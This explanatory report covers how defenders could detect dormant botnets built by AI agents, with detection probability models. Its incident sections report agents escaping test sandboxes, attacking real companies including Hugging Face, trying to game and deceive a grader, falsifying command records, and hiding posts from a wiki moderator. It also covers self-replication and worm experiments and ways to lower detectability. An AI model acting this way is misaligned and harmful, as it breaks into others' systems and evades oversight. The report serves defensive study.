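# Detecting hidden networks of compromised devices built by AI agents

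## What defenders would be looking for

A hidden network of compromised devices is a set of computers, routers, cameras and online accounts that an intruder has broken into one by one and holds in reserve, without the owners or defenders knowing. Criminals and intelligence services have built such networks for years. The newer worry is that AI agents could build one. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands, toward a goal. Many agents working in parallel could break into more devices than any human crew has time for, then wait, doing nothing an owner would notice, until they held enough to cause serious harm.

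Most break-ins are discovered through their consequences, such as encrypted files, missing money, or a website that stops responding. A network of compromised devices that has not yet been used has produced none of these, so defenders have to look for the access itself and for whatever the intruder uses to keep it and control the devices.

### One router, then many

A dental practice might have an old internet router whose manufacturer no longer issues security fixes. An intruder's program finds the router over the internet and exploits a known flaw in its software to run commands on it. The router is now compromised, but a restart could undo the intruder's work. To keep its access, the intruder leaves software called an implant or adds its own login. Lasting unauthorised access to a device, account or online service is called a foothold. The practice's internet connection still works as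 before, so nobody there has a reason to check the router.

The implant needs a way to receive orders. Every few hours it might send a short message, called a beacon, to a server that the intruder controls, and usually the server has no orders to send back. The route these messages take is the command channel. If the intruder repeats the process on ten thousand routers, one order through the channel sets them all working at once. The routers now form a botnet, a set of compromised devices under common control. In some botnets, the devices pass orders among themselves instead of relying on one server, so defenders have no single machine to seize.

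A foothold is dormant when it is in place and usable but has done nothing harmful yet. A dormant foothold can still be visible to defenders, as the dentist's router is when it sends its beacon. An implant that beacons monthly gives defenders less to detect than one that beacons hourly, but its controller also knows less about which devices still work. Some footholds involve no implant, so a search for malicious files would find nothing. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can log in as an employee and use the organisation's own administrative tools, which security staff call living off the land.

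Botnets can grow very large without AI. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that in March 2026 authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada moved against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, most of them cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had sold access to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. Mirai, a botnet of 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and passed 600,000 that November. Networks like these draw attention when their operators use them, so one held in reserve would give investigators no attacks to trace.

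Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use the arms company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage version: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing a tool to fit the weakness), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on the objective. A dormant network has completed the first six stages on each device and stopped. In their scenario, a state orders an AI system to disrupt an election. The system finds the voter registration server and its backups, and installs software that gives it lasting access. It then follows the news until eight days before the vote, when it wipes everything.

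In 2025, Dubber and Lazar judged that AI tools could already handle, or nearly handle, every stage except the last, and were weakest at deciding on the final action independently. That weakness offers little reassurance about hidden networks, which can grow for months before they need the final stage.

### Three cases that call for different searches

Where a search should start depends on who or what directs the network.

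A criminal group or an intelligence service may direct the agents, setting the aim and leaving them to do the breaking in. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Google and Anthropic described new cases of state-backed and profit-seeking hackers who used swarms of agents to automate attacks. Some of those who ran into safeguards in Claude, Anthropic's model, switched to openly available models. Investigators can follow the people behind such a network through their accounts, payments, working habits or motive.

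Agents may also overstep while pursuing a legitimately assigned task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two specialists who reject the word "rogue" for that episode. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents, placed in a badly secured test environment, did what their training rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributes the break-in to negligence.

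Both may well be right about blame, but the affected organisation has the same intruder to find either way. The distinction does change where to look first, because overstepping agents run on computing power supplied by their developer, who has records of them and can stop them. Stopping them does not remove an implant they have left in somebody else's system or cancel a password they have stolen, and whoever finds that foothold later may not know where it came from.

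In the remaining case, the agents act outside anyone's control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, described to Ortutay how this might happen. An agent arranges to run on a cloud provider's hardware, either by paying or by charging someone else's account unnoticed, and its developer can then no longer shut it down. Defenders would have nobody to arrest and no developer's logs to read. They would have to look for what keeps the agents running: cloud accounts with no real customer behind them, or machines running a model that their owners never installed.

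A network can pass from one of these cases to another. Dubber and Lazar argue that states have reasons to field autonomous cyber weapons before fully testing them. One reason is that threatening electricity, fuel and water is a powerful means of coercion. Another is the appeal of a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate on its own if an attack cut off its government. If a state lost control of such a weapon, the weapon would keep its existing footholds. Even if defenders had correctly attributed the network to a government, that government could no longer call it off.

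### What a network needs in order to last

The uncontrolled case is usually called rogue replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as an agent, or a small set of agents, gaining the ability to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The result is a self-sustaining population of agents that continues after its original task ends and operates without anyone's authorization.

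The agent needs the files of its own model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the files and run them out of the developer's sight; otherwise the agent has to steal them. It also needs machines powerful enough for inference, which means running the model to get its output. It has to start a working copy on those machines, and the copies then have to find money or stolen computing capacity to run more copies. The population grows only if new copies start faster than defenders remove existing ones. If it would otherwise double every month, defenders have to remove more than half of it every month to make it shrink.

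*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the copies can evolve, because those that are better at hiding or earning money will replace those that are worse. A partial clean-up would therefore tend to leave the copies that are hardest to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists measures against rogue replication, such as caps on the number of copies and on total spending, but the organisation that deploys the agent controls these. Once the copies are outside that organisation's control, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

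According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, tests by the evaluation organisation METR in 2023 showed that GPT-4 and Claude could find computing resources on websites and set up basic servers for inference. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay in September 2026 that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), published that May, had already reported experiments in which models hacked other machines and copied themselves onto them, including along a chain of machines in widely separated places.

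The same paper distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative. It predicts extra barriers for the second kind, partly because current systems may lack any persistent motivation to copy themselves, although agents have attempted it in controlled evaluations. On that evidence, agents have become able to replicate before having a lasting motive to do so, and people who deliberately release AI worms are the more immediate danger.

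Rogue replication is a model of how many copies of an AI there might be, but a hidden network could be very large even with only a few copies. A large model's files run to hundreds of gigabytes, while an implant on a compromised device may take up a few megabytes or less. A compromised office router could not run the model, but it could carry out instructions from a model running elsewhere. A shortage of suitable data centres would therefore limit the number of copies much more than the number of devices they control.

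A second threat model starts from the work involved in keeping such an operation alive, which divides into five core tactics:

1. Establishing and maintaining infrastructure. The agents need host machines, the model's files, software that turns the model's output into commands, and network connections that do not lead straight back to them.
2. Coordination, command and control. Copies have to share what they know and get orders to the implants. They can do this through one central server, through layers of intermediaries, or as a swarm that settles its decisions collectively and has no head to remove.
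3. Acquiring computing power and money. Large cloud companies check who their customers are. Smaller markets that take cryptocurrency check less, and stolen account credentials avoid the purchase altogether, at the risk that the real account holder notices the bill.
4. Evading detection and shutdown.
5. Adapting and improving, for instance by replacing tools that defenders have learned to recognise or by moving to a better model.

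A human operator can take over part of this work, for example by renting the servers beforehand or by rebuilding the network after a takedown (a planned action that cuts a network's controller off from the compromised devices). Each intervention gives investigators another chance to identify the operator. Agents without a sponsor have to manage all five tactics themselves for as long as the network waits, and a serious failure at any one of them could expose the network or leave it without the resources it needs. Even if the agents were gone, the implants would stay on the devices until someone removed them, and another intruder who learned to use the command channel could take them over.

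### Amodei's warning, and how much of it survives

The idea reached a wide audience in September 2026 through *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He warns that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

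Amodei bases his warning on two observations. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. The second is that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had assigned to them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them, though they did little damage. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment, meaning the same readiness to pursue ends its developers did not intend, could have caused a catastrophe. His warning concerns what a swarm could do if capabilities keep improving and safeguards do not, and he offers it as a reason to slow AI development.

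Security practitioners objected at once. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, told Sabin that the idea was "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown the steps from concept to reality. Sabin adds that Amodei gave few specifics, and that the Hugging Face agents had been in a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The criticism is fair, because to get from an attack on one company to a lasting hold on the internet, agents would have to use all five core tactics for months against people who fight back. Agents that ran on their developer's computing power are also weak evidence that agents could find their own. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, regards the need for computing power as a constraint that no earlier botnet had.

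Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that the internet runs on so many separate networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to picture. Dhamani added that it would help to know what "take over" means in practice.

History partly supports Dhamani. Rohlf (2024) recalls in *AI Replication* that in the internet's early days, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) could reach a double-digit percentage of all hosts within hours. Such outbreaks became rarer in the 2010s as software became more varied and harder to exploit, fixes arrived sooner, and defenders learned to respond together. One of their methods is to redirect infected devices to sinkholes, servers that the defenders control, to count the devices and cut them off.

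Rohlf also thought replication by AI extremely unlikely in the short to medium term because no model in 2024 could exploit systems in real time. That part of the argument is now out of date. Rohlf also attributed the decline of worms to attackers preferring stealth and saving their best vulnerabilities for espionage and sabotage. This explanation is less reassuring than it looks, since it means that internet-wide outbreaks became less common partly because attackers found hidden access more valuable.

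Dhamani's objection and the history of worms are reasons to doubt that agents could seize everything, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they could build a network large enough to do harm. The practitioners who share some of Amodei's concern focus on this smaller network. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, expects that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

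Ortutay recounts how a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The accident showed how far trouble at one supplier can spread. Ortutay adds that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences, so there will be vulnerable targets for some time.

The claim about the entire internet is therefore the weakest part of Amodei's warning, and the danger does not depend on it. There is also no set number of devices at which defenders should start worrying. Several hundred thousand compromised cameras can take a website offline by flooding it with traffic. A few footholds at the right software suppliers could reach far more people, and in Dubber and Lazar's election scenario, one server and its backups are enough.

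### The questions, in order

A defender who suspects a hidden network has five questions to answer, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Is anything there? A dormant foothold lengthens dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. Defenders can search their own systems, watch for beacons, or set up honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do.
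2. Is it one network? Ten compromised routers may be the work of ten unrelated intruders. Investigators usually connect cases through indicators, specific traces such as a file's fingerprint or an internet address that recur from one victim to the next. Agents that prepared fresh tools for every device would leave fewer of them.
3. Who or what runs it? The answer settles whether to go after a person, telephone a developer or cut off a supply of computing power.
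4. How large is it? The devices that defenders have found are a sample, and probably a skewed one, since careless footholds turn up first.
5. Can defenders remove it? They may get only one attempt under good conditions. A takedown that reaches half of the devices also alerts the controller, who can put the other half to use the same day.

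## What AI agents have done so far, in tests and in the open

During 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, kept their access for days and worked together in the hundreds. No known incident shows agents holding many footholds unused until a chosen moment, which would make a hidden network dangerous. But most of the agents in these incidents were either very noisy or running on the systems of a developer that recorded what they did, so quieter agents elsewhere may have gone undetected.

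### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents contacted one another, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents’ messages to one another. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

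The agents' instructions were to break into one target program through one specified flaw. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. This task is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym targets, and agents given those targets started looking for other ways to get a passing score. Their search led them to Artifactory, a server from which all the agents downloaded software packages. On July 8, one agent found that it could create folders there and used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

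Within hours, the agents on this message board had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI did not use such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined scorer worked.

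On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and at about 16:00 UTC another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They gained administrator-level control of several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of these servers.

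The agents also built the parts of a botnet. One agent installed a small control program on the compromised servers, which sent a beacon to announce each new server, checked a public Hugging Face dataset for orders every five seconds, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later and more detailed account, adds that an agent set up self-restarting footholds on eleven machines. The implants and their command channel were real, but a program that makes contact this often is far from dormant.

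Wijk and colleagues describe a fairly organised group of agents. One agent with a large budget of running time sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Other agents specialised in one part of the attack. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

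The agents' organisation was also fragile. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them. The attack then lost most of its momentum, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

The agents made some effort to falsify the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, around 7% of those examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, never people. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and it made errors they did not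 catch for some time. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. That is a short dwell time, but it was long enough for the agents to reach private databases and source code. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but these got too little priority and nobody put them together until late. Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. When it published its disclosure on July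 16, it still did not know whose agents had broken in or which model they ran on.

The warning signs at OpenAI went back much further. Agents had been leaving each other notes on Artifactory since May, during training, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. The company's technical report shows how often somebody saw part of what was happening:

- Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
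- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed Artifactory, responders found an unauthorised user account and added software that gave the agents lasting control of the server. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on a fresh copy two days later.
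- On July 19, unusual account activity set off another alert. This time OpenAI stopped the tests.

On July 5, responders discovered that the agents had lasting control of a server at a leading AI company. The agents had held it for nine days, since June 26, and were discovered because they overloaded the machine. The June 27 alert could have exposed them a week earlier, but the responders treated what they saw as odd behaviour within a test, and the leaders of the response teams did not understand the significance of the message board.

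In mid-July, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew everything that had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the July 16 disclosure to ask whether OpenAI, as a customer, had been affected. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same agents, nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

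The closest thing to a dormant foothold in this incident appeared inside OpenAI. On July 13, agents stole a key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI points out that they didn't need an implant, since they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. The key had probably gone unused for about six days, and it was still useful to agents that had taken no part in the theft. Nothing suggests that anyone left it there with a plan to wait before using it.

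From there the agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's own machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Early on July 20, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An intruder with that many ways back in is hard to remove, even when they are all in one company's systems and the company can switch off the agents.

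### The German wiki

Other agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had meanwhile been using a public wiki as a message board, according to a group of independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective. Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported the group's findings in September. The site, DseWiki, is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit and that had largely fallen out of use. The agents shared answers to test questions and discussed ways out of the restricted environment OpenAI had placed them in. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a press article on the findings, says that the agents also exchanged ideas for attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators.

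The article counts 3,700 different names that agents used to sign their messages over six weeks. The number of agents may differ, since one agent could have used several names. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports more than 15,000 edits.

It also says that nobody noticed until late August, but in the timeline compiled by Willison, the first posts appeared on May 24, and a human moderator spotted them on June 2 and removed them as spam. The moderator was right that the posts did not belong there, but had no reason to suspect a group of AI agents. Two weeks later, the volume rose sharply, to about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19, the agents noticed that somebody was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ so that they would be deleted last. Activity stopped on June 22,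 presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but resumed for a last burst on July 1 and 2.

The researchers discovered that AI agents had written the posts nearly three months after the moderator's first clean-up. They found this by reading the posts, which had been public throughout. The agents had set up a shared channel on a third party's website and took simple steps to preserve it once a person started to remove it. Writing on the wiki required no break-in, so the episode is not evidence that agents compromised devices.

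Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites within days of the first report, and Fortune soon put the number of additional sites at 12. On some of these, agents had posted messages or shared data with each other. These later finds are less certain than the wiki because the link to OpenAI rests mostly on what outsiders could infer from the traces.

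### Anthropic's four incidents

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

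The four incidents comprise seven runs. In each run, a single agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. People had told the agent to break into a fictional target and had said it had no internet access. A configuration mistake gave it access, and it attacked real organisations. In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the company was real. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

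Claude Mythos 5 came closest to spreading from machine to machine. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and in that time 15 systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the agent used its credentials to get further into the company's systems. The agent had not come across the company before the scanner picked up the package.

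Anthropic's search found these break-ins long after they happened. The earliest of the first three happened in April and was found in late July, and the one from January went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in the first group, and neither had detected anything. That is a tiny sample, but the break-ins used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide them. An intruder who tried to stay hidden would have been even harder to detect.

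Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It found no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. These agents were not building a network, and the accounts include no attempt to keep access for later.

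Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar episode reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Axios notes that Meta has also said one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

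### People directing agents

In all the incidents so far, people had given agents a legitimate task and the agents went beyond it. Other people have used agents to attack on purpose. The security firm Trend Micro used session logs from Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets an AI model work from a computer's command line, to reconstruct a botnet that its operator ran through the program. Acronis, another security firm, gave the name BOSSAI to an operation that used 12 agents. The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025 was also a deliberate attack using agents.

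Twelve agents is far fewer than the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, but the number matters less when a person is in charge. The operator decides when to attack, so an agent needs no motive of its own to wait and can leave the devices alone until ordered to act. Session logs are unusually good evidence in such a case because they can show both the operator's requests and the agent's actions. Investigators who have only an infected device can see what a command did, but not the operator's request that led to it.

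### What the tests add

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run of a controlled test. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. The models had no human help and did original security research to succeed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, had never taken over the network.

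The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is strong evidence that agents can break into a well-protected organisation when nobody is watching, but it provides little evidence about whether they could stay there for months while a security team looked for them.

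Other experiments have tested whether AI agents can spread by copying models to new machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes more than 1,000 experiments in which researchers at Palisade Research instructed a model to break into a server, copy a model's files to it, and start a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts in which it did not refuse, while Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, succeeded in 81%. Both installed the open-weight model Qwen because they had no access to their own files. When Qwen models tried to copy themselves, their highest success rate was 33%.

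In one run, a Qwen model given a single prompt at the start spread from a machine in Canada through the United States and Finland to India. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different kind of flaw, installed another copy and passed the prompt on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or under an hour for each new machine.

That speed comes from a chain that succeeded, but most attempts failed. In a separate series with a larger Qwen model, 19% of attempts produced a working copy on the first machine. When the researchers started again from such a copy, the rate was 9% for the second machine and 6% for the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one more. Software can make 17 attempts quickly, but each failure may leave traces on a real network. The targets were also easy, each with a single known weakness and no defences. The researchers had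 set up each machine to lead to the next target, so the model did not have to find victims across the open internet.

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm the researchers had built, in conditions closer to those inside a company. The worm devises a separate attack for each machine it meets and runs its open-weight model on machines it has already captured. An attacker would therefore pay nothing extra for each new infection, and no AI company could stop the worm by cutting off its access to a model.

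The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, including ordinary computers and smart devices. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that on average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws made public after its model's training ended.

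The same review describes this as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, which seems right. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and Guan and colleagues avoided making the worm stealthy. Dividing a network into separate sections, cancelling stolen credentials and patching would still have blocked the worm's routes. The experiment establishes that a network of infected machines could supply some of its own computing power. If enough of the captured machines had suitable processors, the network could keep running after defenders found and removed the original attacker.

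### Which steps are on record

A hidden network has to complete five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | In the open | In tests | Not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | Yes: 41 servers at Hugging Face, and real organisations in all four Anthropic incidents | Yes: a hardened simulated company network, and weakly protected laboratory machines | Agents without a human operator breaking into thousands of devices with different owners |
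| Persist | Yes, for days: nine on OpenAI's package server, and self-restarting footholds on eleven Hugging Face machines | In part: copies that ran on captured machines, in experiments of up to a week | Agents keeping access for months while defenders searched for them |
| Coordinate | Yes: about 1,200 agents on one message board, and 3,700 names on the wiki | In part: captured machines ran the model that directed the worm | A large group that stayed organised after losing its developer's computers |
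| Wait | No: a stolen key lay unused for days, apparently by accident | Not tested in these experiments | Agents deliberately leaving many working footholds idle |
| Act together | In part: about 700 agents attacked one company | Not tested in these experiments | Footholds in many organisations used at the same moment for one purpose |

No recorded case shows agents holding many footholds in reserve, but they may be able to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a test to pass and limited time to run, so they had nothing to gain from leaving a foothold idle. Waiting also takes less skill than breaking in, since an implant can stay inactive until it receives orders. Keeping access and computing power over time is harder, and nobody has observed agents doing that for more than a few days in the open.

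The known cases are also a poor sample of what may exist. The agents at Hugging Face performed thousands of actions within days, and those on the wiki made thousands of edits in public. Anthropic's agents were quieter, and their break-ins were discovered because the company had kept transcripts. If an intruder ran an open-weight model on stolen machines, no developer would have transcripts to search. Defenders have most reason to fear a network of this kind that acts slowly, and these methods of discovery would be most likely to miss it.

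The absence of a known case is stronger evidence when defenders were more likely to find one. If they would by now have had a 90% chance of discovering an existing network of a certain kind, finding none should cut the odds that one exists to a tenth of their previous value. If the chance was only 10%, the odds should fall by just a tenth. The chance of discovery is probably closer to 90% for a network of several hundred thousand devices that all contact the same server every hour, and closer to 10% for a few dozen footholds at software suppliers, kept open with stolen passwords.

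## How the chance of discovery depends on size, waiting time and similarity

Defenders can use the number of footholds in a network, the time it has waited and the chance that somebody notices any given foothold to estimate how likely they are to have found the network by now. Large networks are much harder to hide than their individual devices. The value of the first discovery is harder to estimate, because one foothold may lead defenders to all the others or to hardly any.

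### The first discovery

Suppose a network has N footholds, and each month there is a chance p that somebody notices a given foothold and understands what it is. A single foothold escapes for one month with probability 1 − p. For the network to stay hidden for t months, every foothold has to escape in every month, which takes N × t separate escapes. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore:

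1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If a network has 10,000 footholds and a monthly p of 1 in 100,000, the chance that anyone discovers one particular foothold within 12 months is about 1 in 8,300. The chance of at least one discovery across the whole network in that time is about 70%. The mean wait for the first discovery is 1/(Np), or 10 months, but the wait varies a good deal, and about 5% of such networks would still be undiscovered after 30 months.

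Nobody knows the value of p. It cannot be estimated from published dwell times alone, because they cover only the intrusions that somebody found. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a case that allows a rough check. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection. If an average of 185,000 machines were infected over two months, a p of 1 in 100,000 would have given defenders a 98% chance of discovering the worm. With a p of about 2 in 1,000,000, the chance would have been about 50%. Conficker is famous partly because it spread so well, so p may usually be higher.

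| Footholds | Found within a year if p is 1 in 100,000 | Mean wait | Found within a year if p is 2 in 1,000,000 | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 83 years | 0.2% | 417 years |
| 1,000 | 11% | 8 years | 2% | 42 years |
| 10,000 | 70% | 10 months | 21% | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1 month | 91% | 5 months |

A hundred footholds at well-chosen software suppliers could therefore stay hidden until the software containing them is retired. Defenders will not find a network that small by chance, so they have to raise p where a few footholds would do the most damage.

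The same odds affect how long an intruder should wait. Axelrod and Iliev define persistence as the chance that an unused means of attack will still work in the next period, such as a year later. In one example, a die decides each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and using the means of attack halves its chance of surviving the year. With a persistence of 30%, the owner does best to attack at once, however low the stakes. With 90%, the owner does best to wait for stakes of at least 3. If one discovery would ruin the whole network, a network of 10,000 footholds has a yearly persistence of about 30% at the higher value of p, and one of 1,000 has almost 90%. Better detection therefore discourages waiting. This keeps networks smaller but could also lead to an earlier attack. An intruder who cares mostly about rare, very high stakes, such as a war, would wait longer.

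Many networks also grow while they wait. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for how far a plant disease has spread when inspectors first detect it. Applied to footholds, the formula gives a mean size at first discovery of roughly r/p, where r is the monthly growth rate. With growth of 10% a month and a p of 1 in 100,000, the mean is 10,000 footholds, with a 5% chance that the network passes 30,000 before it is discovered. If the network doubled every month, the mean would be about 69,000. If nobody could detect a foothold during its first six months, the mean at 10% growth would rise from 10,000 to about 18,000.

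### What one discovery exposes

Let s be the share of the remaining footholds that defenders can find after one discovery. If every device carries the same implant, the implant's fingerprint identifies them all and s is close to 1. If s is 0.01, the first discovery in a network of 10,000 reveals about 100 footholds and leaves about 9,900 hidden. If defenders then only waited for more chance discoveries, each exposing 1% of the remaining footholds, they would need more than 80 years to expose half the network at a p of 1 in 100,000. In practice, a discovery would prompt a search, which raises p, but searchers need to know what to look for.

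Botnets have had a high s because copying one program takes much less work than writing thousands. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that botnets and worms take the same steps on every machine, so one patch or shared signature can stop all of them.

Crackonosh is a botnet that secretly mines cryptocurrency on gamers' computers. Its members look for one another through a network port that changes every midnight. Each computer calculates the new port number from the date and a secret they all share, so an analyst who took the program apart could predict every future port. In *Hunting in the Dark*, Gao, Collins and colleagues (2025) used the analyst's script to identify infected computers in traffic reaching large blocks of unused internet addresses. They counted about 90,000 infected addresses a day in October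 2022 and 26,000 in February 2025. The antivirus company Avast had described Crackonosh publicly in 2021, so the botnet survived even though its high s had made it visible.

Agents could lower s by writing a different implant for each device, entering by a different route and varying what they do afterwards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which uses a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A file fingerprint taken from one copy would soon be useless for finding others.

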